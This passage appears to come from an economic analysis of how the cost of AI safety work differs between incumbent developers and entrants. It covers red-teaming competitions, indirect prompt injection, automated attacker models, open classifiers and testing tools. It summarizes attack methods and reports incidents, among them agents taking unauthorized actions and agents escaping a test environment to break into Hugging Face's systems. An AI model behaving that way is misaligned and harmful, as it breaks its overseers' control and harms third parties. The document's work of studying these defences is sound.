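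Nobody has established a learning rate for AI safety, so the 20% is only an illustration. It is also unclear whether to measure experience in queries answered, attacks found or models released. Volume alone may matter little. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve in chips to deliberate work on improving output, with production volume playing a smaller part than most earlier studies assumed. By analogy, a developer that answers a billion harmless queries may learn almost nothing about safety unless it looks for failures among them.

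### Misuse in live traffic and incident reports

Live traffic gives a large developer its most obvious advantage, because a developer that handles more queries sees rare events more often. In the invented example above, the incumbent had 200 times the entrant's revenue. Suppose it also answers 200 times as many queries, a billion a day against five million, and that a new kind of attack appears once in every ten million queries. The incumbent would meet the attack about 100 times a day and, provided it recognized them, could collect 700 examples in a week, while the entrant would need almost four years to collect the same number.

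But developers with a lot of traffic have found the attacks in it less useful than this suggests. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an AI system that OpenAI trained to attack its own models so that it could correct their weaknesses. OpenAI built it partly because collections of attacks from live use and human testers are too small. Models trained on them quickly learn to resist those particular attacks but remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. OpenAI has one of the largest user bases of any AI developer, so if its traffic doesn't supply enough attacks to train on, few firms can have a decisive advantage from traffic alone.

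Traffic also helps most with the product it comes from. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supplier whose customers build competing products on its model. He assumes, without measuring it, that a customer's own safety data is more effective for its tasks than the supplier's, because the customer can collect more relevant examples. In one of his examples, a travel agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice when someone asks about cancelling a booking. A small agency may well have more conversations of that kind than a general-purpose chatbot does. Tsoy applies the assumption only to everyday errors and leaves catastrophic risks aside. An entrant in a narrow market could have more experience with those everyday errors than a large developer does.

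Other companies can learn some of this from incident reports and direct disclosures. OpenAI's tester attacked Vendy, an agent built by the start-up Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and changed its prices and cancelled a customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, so Andon Labs benefited from testing it could hardly have paid for. Most public reports are less useful than a direct disclosure. A competitor that read about the unauthorized actions of Anthropic's agents in 2026 learned what to look for in its own agents, but it would still have to create test cases and find out which fixes work.

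### Bug bounties and public competitions

A developer with little traffic can pay people to attack its system instead. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biological risks an ongoing private program and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which keeps the attacks from people who would misuse them, but also from other developers.

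A bounty can miss serious weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in Anthropic's bounty program found no universal jailbreaks for the intermediate, two-stage version of its classifiers, but expert testers outside the program later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A developer therefore needs more than prize money to find such weaknesses.

Public competitions spread the cost of red-teaming over several developers. The security company Gray Swan AI ran two large ones in 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute and leading developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, in which participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing private data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the second, which dealt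 with hostile instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. An attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per successful attack | about $2.80 | about $4.60 |

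A few dollars per successful attack is cheap, though it excludes staff and computing costs. For an entrant, access to the results matters more than the price. After the spring competition, the organizers selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark and planned to keep a private leaderboard, partly so that developers could not train their models on the answers. After the second competition, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received all the attacks. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, about 1% of the successful ones. Other researchers can ask the organizers to run a model against a larger selection of 2,679 attacks.

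The 95 public attacks are also less informative than most because the organizers chose ones that had failed against every closed model. Dziemian and colleagues reran the selected attacks on all the models and found that those that had beaten a strong model were the most widely effective. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus. Anthropic therefore received the attacks that other developers could have learned the most from. An entrant that builds on Qwen can use the public attacks directly, but one that trains its own model gets much less from them.

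The learning curve gives a rough estimate of this. If experience consisted only of successful attacks, all equally instructive, and 1% of them reached the entrant, its cost would be about 3.3 times the incumbent's in the example with a 64-fold lead. Sharing a quarter of them would reduce that to 1.5 times, and sharing half to about 1.2 times. The two government institutes already hold the full data and could pass more of it to smaller developers they trust. Direct exchange between competitors is more complicated, partly because antitrust law may limit it.

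The results also provide some evidence of how much experience matters. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst result in the competition, and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, although Google had far more users than Anthropic. In the rerun, Grok 4 resisted attacks about as well as OpenAI's models and better than Amazon's, although its developer, xAI, was founded only in 2023. Google then improved quickly. The same attacks that worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training recipe matters more than the raw capability of its models. A firm can evidently develop a good recipe without a long history or the most users. But xAI and Google both have ample money, so their results are weak evidence of what a small entrant could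 do.

Skill was also unevenly spread among the testers. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of the five came from one participant each. A developer that attracts a few exceptional testers may learn more than a developer with a large testing staff. Incumbents can offer them higher pay, but a shared competition gives smaller sponsors access to them too.

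### Diminishing returns and obsolete experience

On a learning curve, each extra unit of experience is worth less than the one before. When the entrant in the example gains one more unit, it doubles its experience and cuts its cost by 20%, while the same unit cuts the incumbent's cost by only 0.5%. But the incumbent also gains experience faster, which limits how much this helps the entrant. If both firms double their experience, the entrant still pays 3.8 times as much per unit, though both costs and the dollar difference between them fall by 20%. The entrant fares better in Tsoy's model, where the cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety data towards a minimum that more data can't lower. Two firms with plenty of data therefore end up with nearly the same cost.

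Evidence from the competition about the returns to testing is less clear. Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of ways to succeed. But many successes were variations on earlier ones, and the largest family contained 63 nearly identical attacks. The number of distinct weaknesses a developer learned about therefore probably grew more slowly than the number of successes.

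Experience can also lose its value as products change. Irwin and Klenow found that experience making one generation of memory chips helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. When the 64K chip replaced the 16K chip, seven firms without production experience entered the market and five established ones left. AI developers replace their models much faster than chipmakers replaced their products, and old attacks become less effective on newer models. According to The Next Web, more than 90% of the strongest attacks from OpenAI's automated tester worked on an older version of GPT-5, but fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. An incumbent's archive of attacks on earlier models is therefore a smaller obstacle to entry than one would expect from its size.

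Part of the archive does carry over to other models. Attacks from the spring 2025 competition also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not taken part. Methods probably last longer than individual attacks. OpenAI has used increasingly strong automated testers in training every production model since GPT-5.2, and the system for building a tester remains useful after the tester's old attacks stop working. Arrow's point about new problems also favors the leading developers. The firm with the most capable model is usually the first to meet the failures that come with new capabilities, so it can gain new experience as its old experience becomes outdated. An entrant has to pay for new tests with every release from a much smaller revenue.

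### Automated testing

AI systems can now do much of the work that once required a testing team. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain language, then chooses, sets up and runs the tests. It ran 674 attacks on Meta's open-weight model Llama Scout in about three hours, without anyone writing code. The process takes weeks when people assemble the tests by hand. *AutoRISE* (2026) reports two automated searches that together took about 15 hours and cost $115.85 in fees for using other firms' models. Applying the results to another model costs $1 to $3.

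At these prices, even a very small firm can afford routine testing. But a test is useful only if it finds the failures that matter, and that depends heavily on how capable the tester is. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 combinations of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

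This helps many entrants, because a firm whose model is some months behind the leaders can rent a tester stronger than that model, as long as the supplier permits such use. Rented testers also compare well with human ones. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched human testers when it had to submit a single attack, and did better when it could first try attacks on the target and revise them. The incumbent is in a harder position because nobody sells a tester stronger than the best model on the market, so it has to build one or use a model it has not released.

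OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, an attacking model that it trained alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new weaknesses, which gave the defenders harder attacks to train against. The variety of defenders kept the attacker from learning only the weaknesses of one model. According to The Next Web, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from the late-2025 competition, which OpenAI had not used to train it, compared with 13% for human testers.

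Few firms could repeat this. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. If such a run cost $50m, it would take 0.5% of the revenue of an incumbent with sales of $10bn, but all the revenue of an entrant with sales of $50m. OpenAI also adapted tasks it already used to teach its models new abilities, so that models could practice attack and defense on them. An entrant could use open-weight models as defenders, but it would have to find or build a comparable range of tasks.

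Using a strong tester can be expensive even after someone has trained it. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, estimated earlier at just over $1m, would cost about 2.1% of the entrant's revenue and 0.01% of the incumbent's. The two runs in *AutoRISE* cost about one nine-thousandth as much. The tests had different aims, so the comparison doesn't measure value for money, but it shows how widely spending on automated testing now varies.

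Automation has thus removed much of the incumbents' advantage in labor, and little has replaced that advantage over firms well behind the frontier. But a firm that wants to train a leading model would need enough computing power to build its own tester, and strong unreleased models for the tester to practice against. Wallace and colleagues expect this barrier to grow, because each more robust GPT model should help train a better tester, which should in turn make the next model more robust. If they are right, the largest firms will again accumulate experience, this time in their trained testers and models.

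This kind of experience is harder to share than a list of attacks, because a strong automated attacker is dangerous if misused. OpenAI will not release GPT-Red and keeps it separate from the models it deploys, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Other developers can read how OpenAI trained GPT-Red, and OpenAI's customers can buy a model trained against it, but neither group can use it to test their own systems.

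## Publication, open tools and safety bought with a model

Savings from safety research reach smaller firms in three ways. A firm can build its own version of a published method, such as the one behind Constitutional Classifiers, download a finished tool for free, or rent a model that a larger developer has already made safer. Building from a published method takes the most work and gives the firm the most control. Renting a model takes the least work, but the supplier then makes most of the decisions about safety.

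### Absorptive capacity

How much a firm gains from published methods and free tools depends on its absorptive capacity, its ability to understand and apply knowledge produced elsewhere. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who made the term well known in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), argued that a firm gets this ability mostly from what it already knows about related subjects. A firm's own research therefore produces new results and also keeps its staff able to use other people's.

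Cohen and Levinthal had put the idea into a formula a year earlier:

$$z_i = M_i + \gamma_i\Bigl(\theta\sum_{j\neq i} M_j + T\Bigr)$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the useful knowledge that firm *i* gains, *M<sub>i</sub>* is its own research, *θ* is the share of competitors' research that spills over, and *T* is knowledge from sources outside the industry, such as universities. The firm's absorptive capacity, *γ<sub>i</sub>*, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with its own research.

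In the learning-curve example, the incumbent had 64 units of experience, the entrant had 1, and a quarter of the incumbent's experience spilled over to the entrant. If the entrant can use all 16 units that reach it, its unit cost is about 1.5 times the incumbent's. If it can use only a quarter of them, it has 5 units in total and its unit cost is about 2.3 times the incumbent's. Publication therefore helps an entrant with a few safety engineers more than it helps one with none.

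A finished tool requires less expertise to use because its makers have already done much of the work of applying the research. But some of that work depends on the user's own product, so only the user can do it.

### A classifier that works from a written policy

In October 2025, for example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, the reasoning classifier mentioned earlier, after working for months with ROOST, a non-profit that develops open-source tools for online safety. It comes in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and its license lets anyone use it, change it and sell products built on it.

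The model takes a developer's written policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. If the verdict is wrong, the developer can read the reasoning to find the error, then reword the policy without retraining the model.

A firm using the open models needs no labelled training data, largely because OpenAI had already paid for expert judgments. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which the open models are based, by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. A firm should still label a few hundred items itself, because it can't otherwise tell how well the model applies the firm's policy.

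In the hardest of OpenAI's three tests, a model received several policies at once and scored only if its verdict was right on every one. Both open models did better on this test than GPT-5 with reasoning, a much more capable general model. They also came out slightly ahead on a moderation dataset OpenAI published in 2022, although their lead over Safety Reasoner was not statistically significant. On ToxicChat, a public set of real queries to a chatbot, both fell slightly behind GPT-5 and Safety Reasoner. By OpenAI's own tests, at least, an entrant can get roughly the quality of Safety Reasoner, the company's internal tool.

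OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on enough labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning is slow and expensive at scale. A developer can avoid the delay by letting content through while checking it in the background, then stepping in if the check finds a problem. That may be acceptable for a forum post, but much less so for instructions that someone could copy within seconds.

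The second limit affects small firms too. In the earlier invented examples, the reasoning classifier cost an extra tenth of a cent per query and the entrant answered five million queries a day. Checking every query would cost $5,000 a day, or about 3.7% of the entrant's revenue. If a small classifier first picked out the 10% of queries that needed a closer look, the reasoning classifier would cost about 0.37% of revenue. The free model saves the fixed cost of labelling, but the entrant still needs some engineering to keep the per-use cost down.

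Writing the policy also takes expertise. In March 2026 OpenAI released ready-made policies for products that teenagers use, covering subjects such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and violent role-play. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, because this takes knowledge of both the subject and AI. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advised on the policies, said many developers start from scratch. The ready-made policies directly replace some of the absorptive capacity a developer would otherwise need, but not all of it. OpenAI calls them a starting point and says they do not reflect all of its internal policies.

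### Whether open classifiers give false security

Some safety researchers worried that the release would leave companies feeling safer than they were. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) quotes David Krueger, a professor of AI safety at the Canadian institute Mila, as saying that open models of this kind can help attackers as well as defenders. A firm that relied on the classifier might not notice that attackers had learned to get past it.

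Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted there might be some short-term harm but expected open study to produce stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so it is useful to give developers something that stops the less determined ones.

These replies are more persuasive for the industry as a whole than for a small firm. Mavroudis noted that OpenAI has other safeguards and teams that continually test them. An entrant may have only the classifier, so it bears more of the short-term risk. How serious this is depends on what the classifier is used for. A review site that misses a few fake reviews has a minor problem, but a firm whose own model can give dangerous scientific advice should not depend on a single public filter.

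John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, raised a separate concern, also quoted by Nolan. If the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, one company's view of safety could become the norm. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* stresses that organizations can apply their own policies instead of OpenAI's. This answers most of the concern, but no policy covers every case, and where a policy's wording is ambiguous, the model may well follow the judgments OpenAI trained it on.

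### Smaller and cheaper classifiers

During 2026, researchers at universities and small companies released classifiers that cost far less to run. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) asked whether having a classifier reason was worth the added running cost. Na trained two versions of Llama 3.2, with about 1.2 billion parameters, on the same 127,465 public examples. One version wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the other gave only the verdict. Their average F1 scores on 13 public tests were almost identical, at 81.35 and 81.42.

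Na also found a likely reason: a reasoning classifier's verdict was in effect fixed before it began to write its reasoning. When he had the classifier write its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs.

He then trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter model that processes the whole text at once without generating any. It scored 82.90, against 82.05 for GuardReasoner-1B, a reasoning classifier three times its size. Na puts LeanGuard's inference cost at about a hundredth of GuardReasoner-1B's.

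The saving in computation is probably smaller than that. Na's estimate assumes that the reasoning classifier processes the entire input again for each of the 100 or so tokens it writes, but software for running language models normally reuses earlier results. With a 512-token input, the reasoning classifier would then process about 612 tokens in all. Since it is about three times as large as LeanGuard, it would do roughly four times as much arithmetic. Writing tokens one at a time uses hardware inefficiently, so the saving in money is probably between fourfold and a hundredfold. The reasoning classifier also still takes much longer to answer.

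When Na set the threshold so that classifiers wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught only 44.8% of harmful ones, though the reasoning classifier caught just 10.1%. Na suggests that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to improve results, and expects it to help with policies that involve several steps. His result therefore does not make gpt-oss-safeguard redundant, and he did not compare it with LeanGuard. LeanGuard learned fixed categories from labelled data, so a firm with an unusual policy would have to retrain it.

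It would not need an enormous dataset, though. LeanGuard's design scored 81.43 when trained on about 32,000 examples, a quarter of the full set. When Na deliberately corrupted 10% of the training labels, the score fell only to 82.16.

A firm can get labels on this scale from another model. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Ferreira Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led from the Brazilian company Quickium did this. The team used Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts from public datasets in 7.9 hours on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory. It then trained much smaller models to reproduce the labels and ran them on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

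| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked | Typical time on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, which supplied the labels | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | seconds |
| Small generative model | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms (compressed version) |
| Small encoder | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

The small models performed almost as well as their teacher, but the teacher missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts. The harmless prompts were deliberately tricky, so false-alarm rates would be lower in ordinary traffic. The encoder's rate was still twice its teacher's, and a firm would have to decide whether the extra speed justified annoying customers with more false alarms.

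Da Cruz Filho and colleagues also tested whether a company loses much by using only datasets that permit commercial use. Adding the restricted data barely changed the overall score and increased false alarms, although they ran this test only once, on one of the simplest models. An entrant that can't afford to license data would therefore be at little disadvantage.

Other small firms have released similar tools. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) presents a family of classifiers from Knowledgator and Wordcab, with multilingual versions trained on translations into 23 languages. The smallest typically returns a result in under 10 milliseconds. Entrants can therefore get cheap classifiers from one another as well as from incumbents.

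These methods change the earlier trade-off between labelling costs and running costs. In the invented example, people labelled the data for $500,000. At a tenth of a cent each, a reasoning model could label 100,000 items for $100. The firm could write a policy, use gpt-oss-safeguard to apply it to past traffic, and train a small classifier on the results. Most of the remaining cost would be staff time for writing the policy and correcting the labels. The labels need correcting because the small classifier also learns the larger model's mistakes. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues, for example, had to correct labels because Llama Guard 3 often failed to flag personal information.

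### Free testing tools

Classifiers reduce the cost of checking each query, and free testing software reduces part of the fixed cost. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework for evaluating models. Each evaluation combines a set of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them and a method of scoring the results. Developers can swap one part without rebuilding the others, so a test written for one model runs on another with little extra work. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than a hundred ready-made evaluations.

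Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates a more open-ended kind of test. A researcher describes a behavior of concern, such as deceiving a user, in plain language. One model then simulates the users and tools, and another scores the tested model's behavior from the transcripts. Anthropic supplied 111 starting instructions and tried the tool on 14 leading models. Petri runs on Inspect, so a firm that has learned one can use the other fairly easily.

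If free tools of this kind cut the fixed safety cost in the original invented example from $10m to $9m for both firms, the entrant saves 2% of its revenue and the incumbent saves 0.01%. The gap between their safety costs as a share of revenue narrows from 19.9 to 17.9 percentage points.

Shared tools also make a small firm's results easier for others to trust. The UK institute used an early version of Petri in its own testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an entrant reports results from the same software, customers can compare them with an incumbent's, which would be hard if the entrant had invented its own tests. Interpreting the results still takes expertise, because a low score for deception might mean that the model is honest or that the simulated situations were unconvincing, and the software alone is not enough to tell which.

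Few reliable figures exist on how many firms use these tools, because free software requires no contract and a download does not show that a firm runs it on real traffic. The evaluator METR has moved from its own software to Inspect. This suggests that Inspect is good enough for demanding users, but METR has far more expertise than a typical start-up.

### What sponsors gain from free tools

The most prominent industry efforts of 2026 came from the chipmaker Nvidia. In September it launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which restricts what AI agents can do on a company's systems. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the platform's two parts. OpenShell, which is free and open-source, runs each agent in a sealed-off environment, limits its access to files and checks its outgoing requests against a policy. The optional second part, Sentry,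 monitors the agent from a separate chip and can stop it within milliseconds.

The sealed environment matters because it does not depend on the agent's good behavior, and a firm can use it even with no influence over the model's training. A start-up building on a rented model might otherwise have spent months developing something similar.

Sentry, however, needs Nvidia's BlueField-4 hardware. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents*, OpenShell also works on other makers' processors, but Nvidia has optimized it for its own Vera processors. Nvidia's (2026) reference design combines the free software with BlueField-4 and Vera. In Teece's terms, Nvidia gives away the part that competitors could easily imitate and sells the complementary asset. An entrant gets the software controls for free but has to pay for Sentry's additional layer,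 which only firms running their own servers can easily install.

Nvidia also benefits if safety concerns stop holding back the use of agents, since agents need a great deal of computing. Offering free software also involves it more closely in its customers' security decisions. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, sees the launch as putting security at the center of the company's AI strategy. He also warns that when one company's code runs under nearly every AI system, a flaw in it affects the whole industry, and cites as an example a critical flaw that researchers found in an earlier Nvidia tool.

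Mascellino reports that more than 100 organizations are working with the platform, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce. This is one of the few adoption figures available for an open safety tool, but it is hard to interpret because "working with" may mean anything from a trial to daily use, and most of the named organizations are large.

Two months earlier, Nvidia had founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which companies share security tools for AI. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 100 partners, including several firms that train their own models and compete with the leading developers, such as Mistral, Cohere and Reflection AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent at the launch, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. Contributions include a Microsoft system in which several agents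 look for software bugs and a Hugging Face file format for storing models without hidden code. Some of these tools existed well before the Alliance, so part of what it does is gather and promote existing work.

The Alliance's most useful contribution for entrants could be SAFE, an exchange it has proposed that would confidentially collect AI incidents and near misses, warn the firms affected and turn repeated failures into shared safeguards. SAFE would increase the share of each developer's experience that spills over to others. Its value would depend largely on whether the developers with the most experience took part.

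The founders of the Open Secure AI Alliance have commercial and political reasons for supporting openness. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that when many organizations can build on capable models, companies compete in chips, applications and services as well as in models. A chipmaker does better with many model developers as customers than with a few powerful ones that can design their own chips. The launch announcement also urges governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models. These interests are a reason for caution about the founders' claims that openness improves security, though they do not make the tools less useful.

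OpenAI may have had a competitive motive too. Anthropic had been winning business customers partly because of its reputation for strong safeguards. Nolan cites a July 2025 estimate that Anthropic had 32% of business use of language models and OpenAI had 25%. OpenAI made one of Anthropic's selling points less distinctive by giving every developer a customizable classifier. Rivalry between incumbents can therefore produce free tools for entrants, at least when the company releasing them expects a competitor to lose more than it does.

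Sponsors can also lose interest. ROOST describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a permanent resource that no one can withdraw, which is true of downloaded copies, but no one has to keep improving them. Nvidia has already retired an earlier free package, and its page for *Safety for Agentic AI* now directs users to something else. A firm that built on the retired package has to pay for the move or maintain the old version itself. The Alliance reduced this risk in September by moving to the Linux Foundation, a neutral host for many open-source projects, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

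### Safety that comes with a rented model

A firm that rents a model gets the results of the supplier's safety training without needing to understand the methods. Tsoy works out how much of this safety a supplier will provide. In his analysis, one supplier serves *m* competing firms. The supplier first decides how much safety data to collect, then bargains with each firm separately over the fee. The firms then decide how much of their own data to add, and finally compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation, but the supplier bears no such costs directly.

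Each firm's cost per unit of output is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(n_{\text{eff}})^{\beta}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = k + n^{\rho}$$

Here *a* is the cost that would remain with unlimited safety data, *b* sets how expensive accidents are, and *β* sets how quickly more data reduces them. The effective amount of safety data, *n*<sub>eff</sub>, combines the firm's own examples, *k*, with the supplier's, *n*. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the supplier's examples are less relevant to the firm's product. With *ρ* at 0.5, a million examples from the supplier are worth 1,000 of the firm's own.

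A firm collects data until another example would cost more than it saves. This sets its target for *n*<sub>eff</sub>, and the firm collects whatever the supplier's data doesn't cover. If the target is 5,000 and the supplier's data is worth 1,000 examples, the firm collects 4,000. If the supplier's data becomes worth 2,000, the firm collects 3,000, which saves it the cost of 1,000 examples but makes its product no safer. The product becomes safer than the firm would have chosen to make it only when the supplier's data is worth more than the target.

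The supplier tends to invest too little because it receives only part of this saving. By the time it negotiates fees, it has already spent the money, and each customer keeps a share of the benefit. If the supplier gets a fraction *φ* of the gains from each deal and charges a flat subscription, its best choice while customers still add data of their own is

$$n^* = \left(\frac{m\,\phi\,\rho\,\lambda}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

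where *λ* is the price of an example for a firm and *λ<sub>p</sub>* is the price for the supplier. Setting *φ* to 1 gives the amount that would be best for the supplier and its customers together.

Suppose 100 customers each have a target of 5,000 examples. An example costs a customer $10 and the supplier 25 cents, *ρ* is 0.5, and the supplier gets half the gains.

| | Supplier's own choice | Best for supplier and customers together |
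|---|---|---|
| Examples the supplier collects | 1 million | 4 million |
| Supplier's cost | $250,000 | $1m |
| Examples each customer still collects | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost to all customers | $4m | $3m |
| Total cost | $4.25m | $4m |

Collecting the extra 3 million examples would cost the supplier $750,000 and save its customers $1m. But the supplier could recover only $500,000 through higher fees, so it stops at 1 million examples. The customers would be better off if they jointly paid it to continue, but no single customer has a reason to pay for a benefit that its competitors would share. Tsoy finds that the supplier invests even less when it charges by the token, as suppliers commonly do, because these fees raise customers' running costs and reduce how much they sell.

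His model also implies a trade-off for entrants. When customers have more bargaining power, they pay lower fees, but the supplier has less reason to make its AI model safer, so it invests less.

Tsoy assumes that all the renting firms are the same size, so he does not directly address the gap between large and small ones, but his formula for the target suggests an answer. When *β* is 1, the target grows with the square root of a firm's output, because a firm that sells more has more to lose from accidents. A firm with a hundredth of the output would aim for 500 effective examples instead of 5,000. The supplier's million examples are worth 1,000 effective examples, so the small firm would collect none of its own and still get twice the safety it would have aimed for. Its accident cost per unit would be five times the larger firm's instead of ten times. Safety built into a rented model therefore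 helps the smallest firms most, even when the supplier provides too little of it.

This applies to firms that build products on rented models. An entrant that trains its own models doesn't benefit and has to compete with products that got their safety from a rented model. Some suppliers also compete with their customers. Tsoy's supplier sells only access to its model, but OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding tools and other finished products, so they may have less reason to improve safety in ways that mainly benefit rivals.

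Renting also makes a firm dependent on safeguards it cannot change. Wheatley recounts how, in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed AI tools, their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers to analyze more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. The account comes from Nvidia, which was arguing for open models. Still, any customer with an unusual but legitimate need could run into the same problem.

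Hugging Face had the staff and equipment to switch models in an emergency. A typical small firm could keep an open-weight model as a backup, but it would have to test that model and add its own classifiers, paying for some of the safety work it had avoided by renting a model.

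## Why a free technique may go unused

Anyone can download an open safety classifier or test suite, but they don't have to run it. In most of the calculations so far, a firm does a certain amount of safety work and adopts any technique that makes the work cheap enough. A firm that never planned to do the work saves nothing when the work gets cheaper. If many entrants are like this, cheaper techniques will lower what safety would cost them without making their models much safer.

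### How developers decide how much safety to buy

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common way of thinking about how developers trade usefulness for safety. A developer wants its system to be useful, for instance by earning revenue or speeding up research, and will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, which Redwood calls its safety budget. The system can be made safer if researchers find techniques that provide more safety for each unit of usefulness lost, or if the developer accepts a larger loss. A developer with a small budget might add a few safeguards, while one with a very large budget could decide not to release a model at all.

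The model assumes that developers choose measures by cost efficiency, the safety gained relative to cost. Redwood thinks this holds in two situations. A "rushed reasonable developer" takes the risks seriously but feels forced to keep going, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. Under "limited political will", the developer cares less about the risks, but people who do care, such as valuable employees who could resign, have some influence over it. The developer agrees to changes up to a certain total cost, and those people ask for the measures that reduce risk the most within that limit. A cheaper technique makes the system safer in both situations.

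The assumption fails when the pressure comes from people who judge safety differently. A developer that wants to calm uninformed critics will choose whatever does so at the lowest cost. Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on points they can justify to their audience, and a law may require a specific measure that legislators chose years earlier. Developers may then adopt a measure that is easy to explain and verify instead of one that works better. Redwood warns that some of the effort could go into "safety theater".

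Under the model, firms may also differ in how much usefulness they will give up for safety. Redwood argues that a developer will give up more as it becomes more powerful, provided that each further gain in capability is worth less to it than the last. By that reasoning, an entrant that is still catching up would accept a smaller loss of usefulness than a leader, even if the same gain in safety reduced usefulness equally for both. Redwood expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because advances spread quickly between AI companies.

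### Techniques that do not suit open-weight models

Some free techniques go unused because they would achieve little. A safety classifier protects a hosted model because the developer controls the servers. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such a developer can also update its filters after release, watch for misuse, cut off a user or shut the system down. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do none of this for the copies people download.

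*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released classifiers to accompany their open models. These help a company that wants its product to behave well, such as the maker of a tutoring app. But they do not stop deliberate misuse, because anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out.

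Cheaper classifiers therefore affect competitors unevenly. In the earlier example, the newer design cut classifier spending from 7.1% of revenue to about 0.2% for a developer that hosts its own models. An open-weight developer that leaves hosting to others spends nothing on classifiers under either design. The newer design therefore removes most of the first developer's cost disadvantage, but it doesn't make the second developer's downloaded models any safer. Many open-weight developers also sell hosted access to their models, and they can use the cheaper classifiers there.

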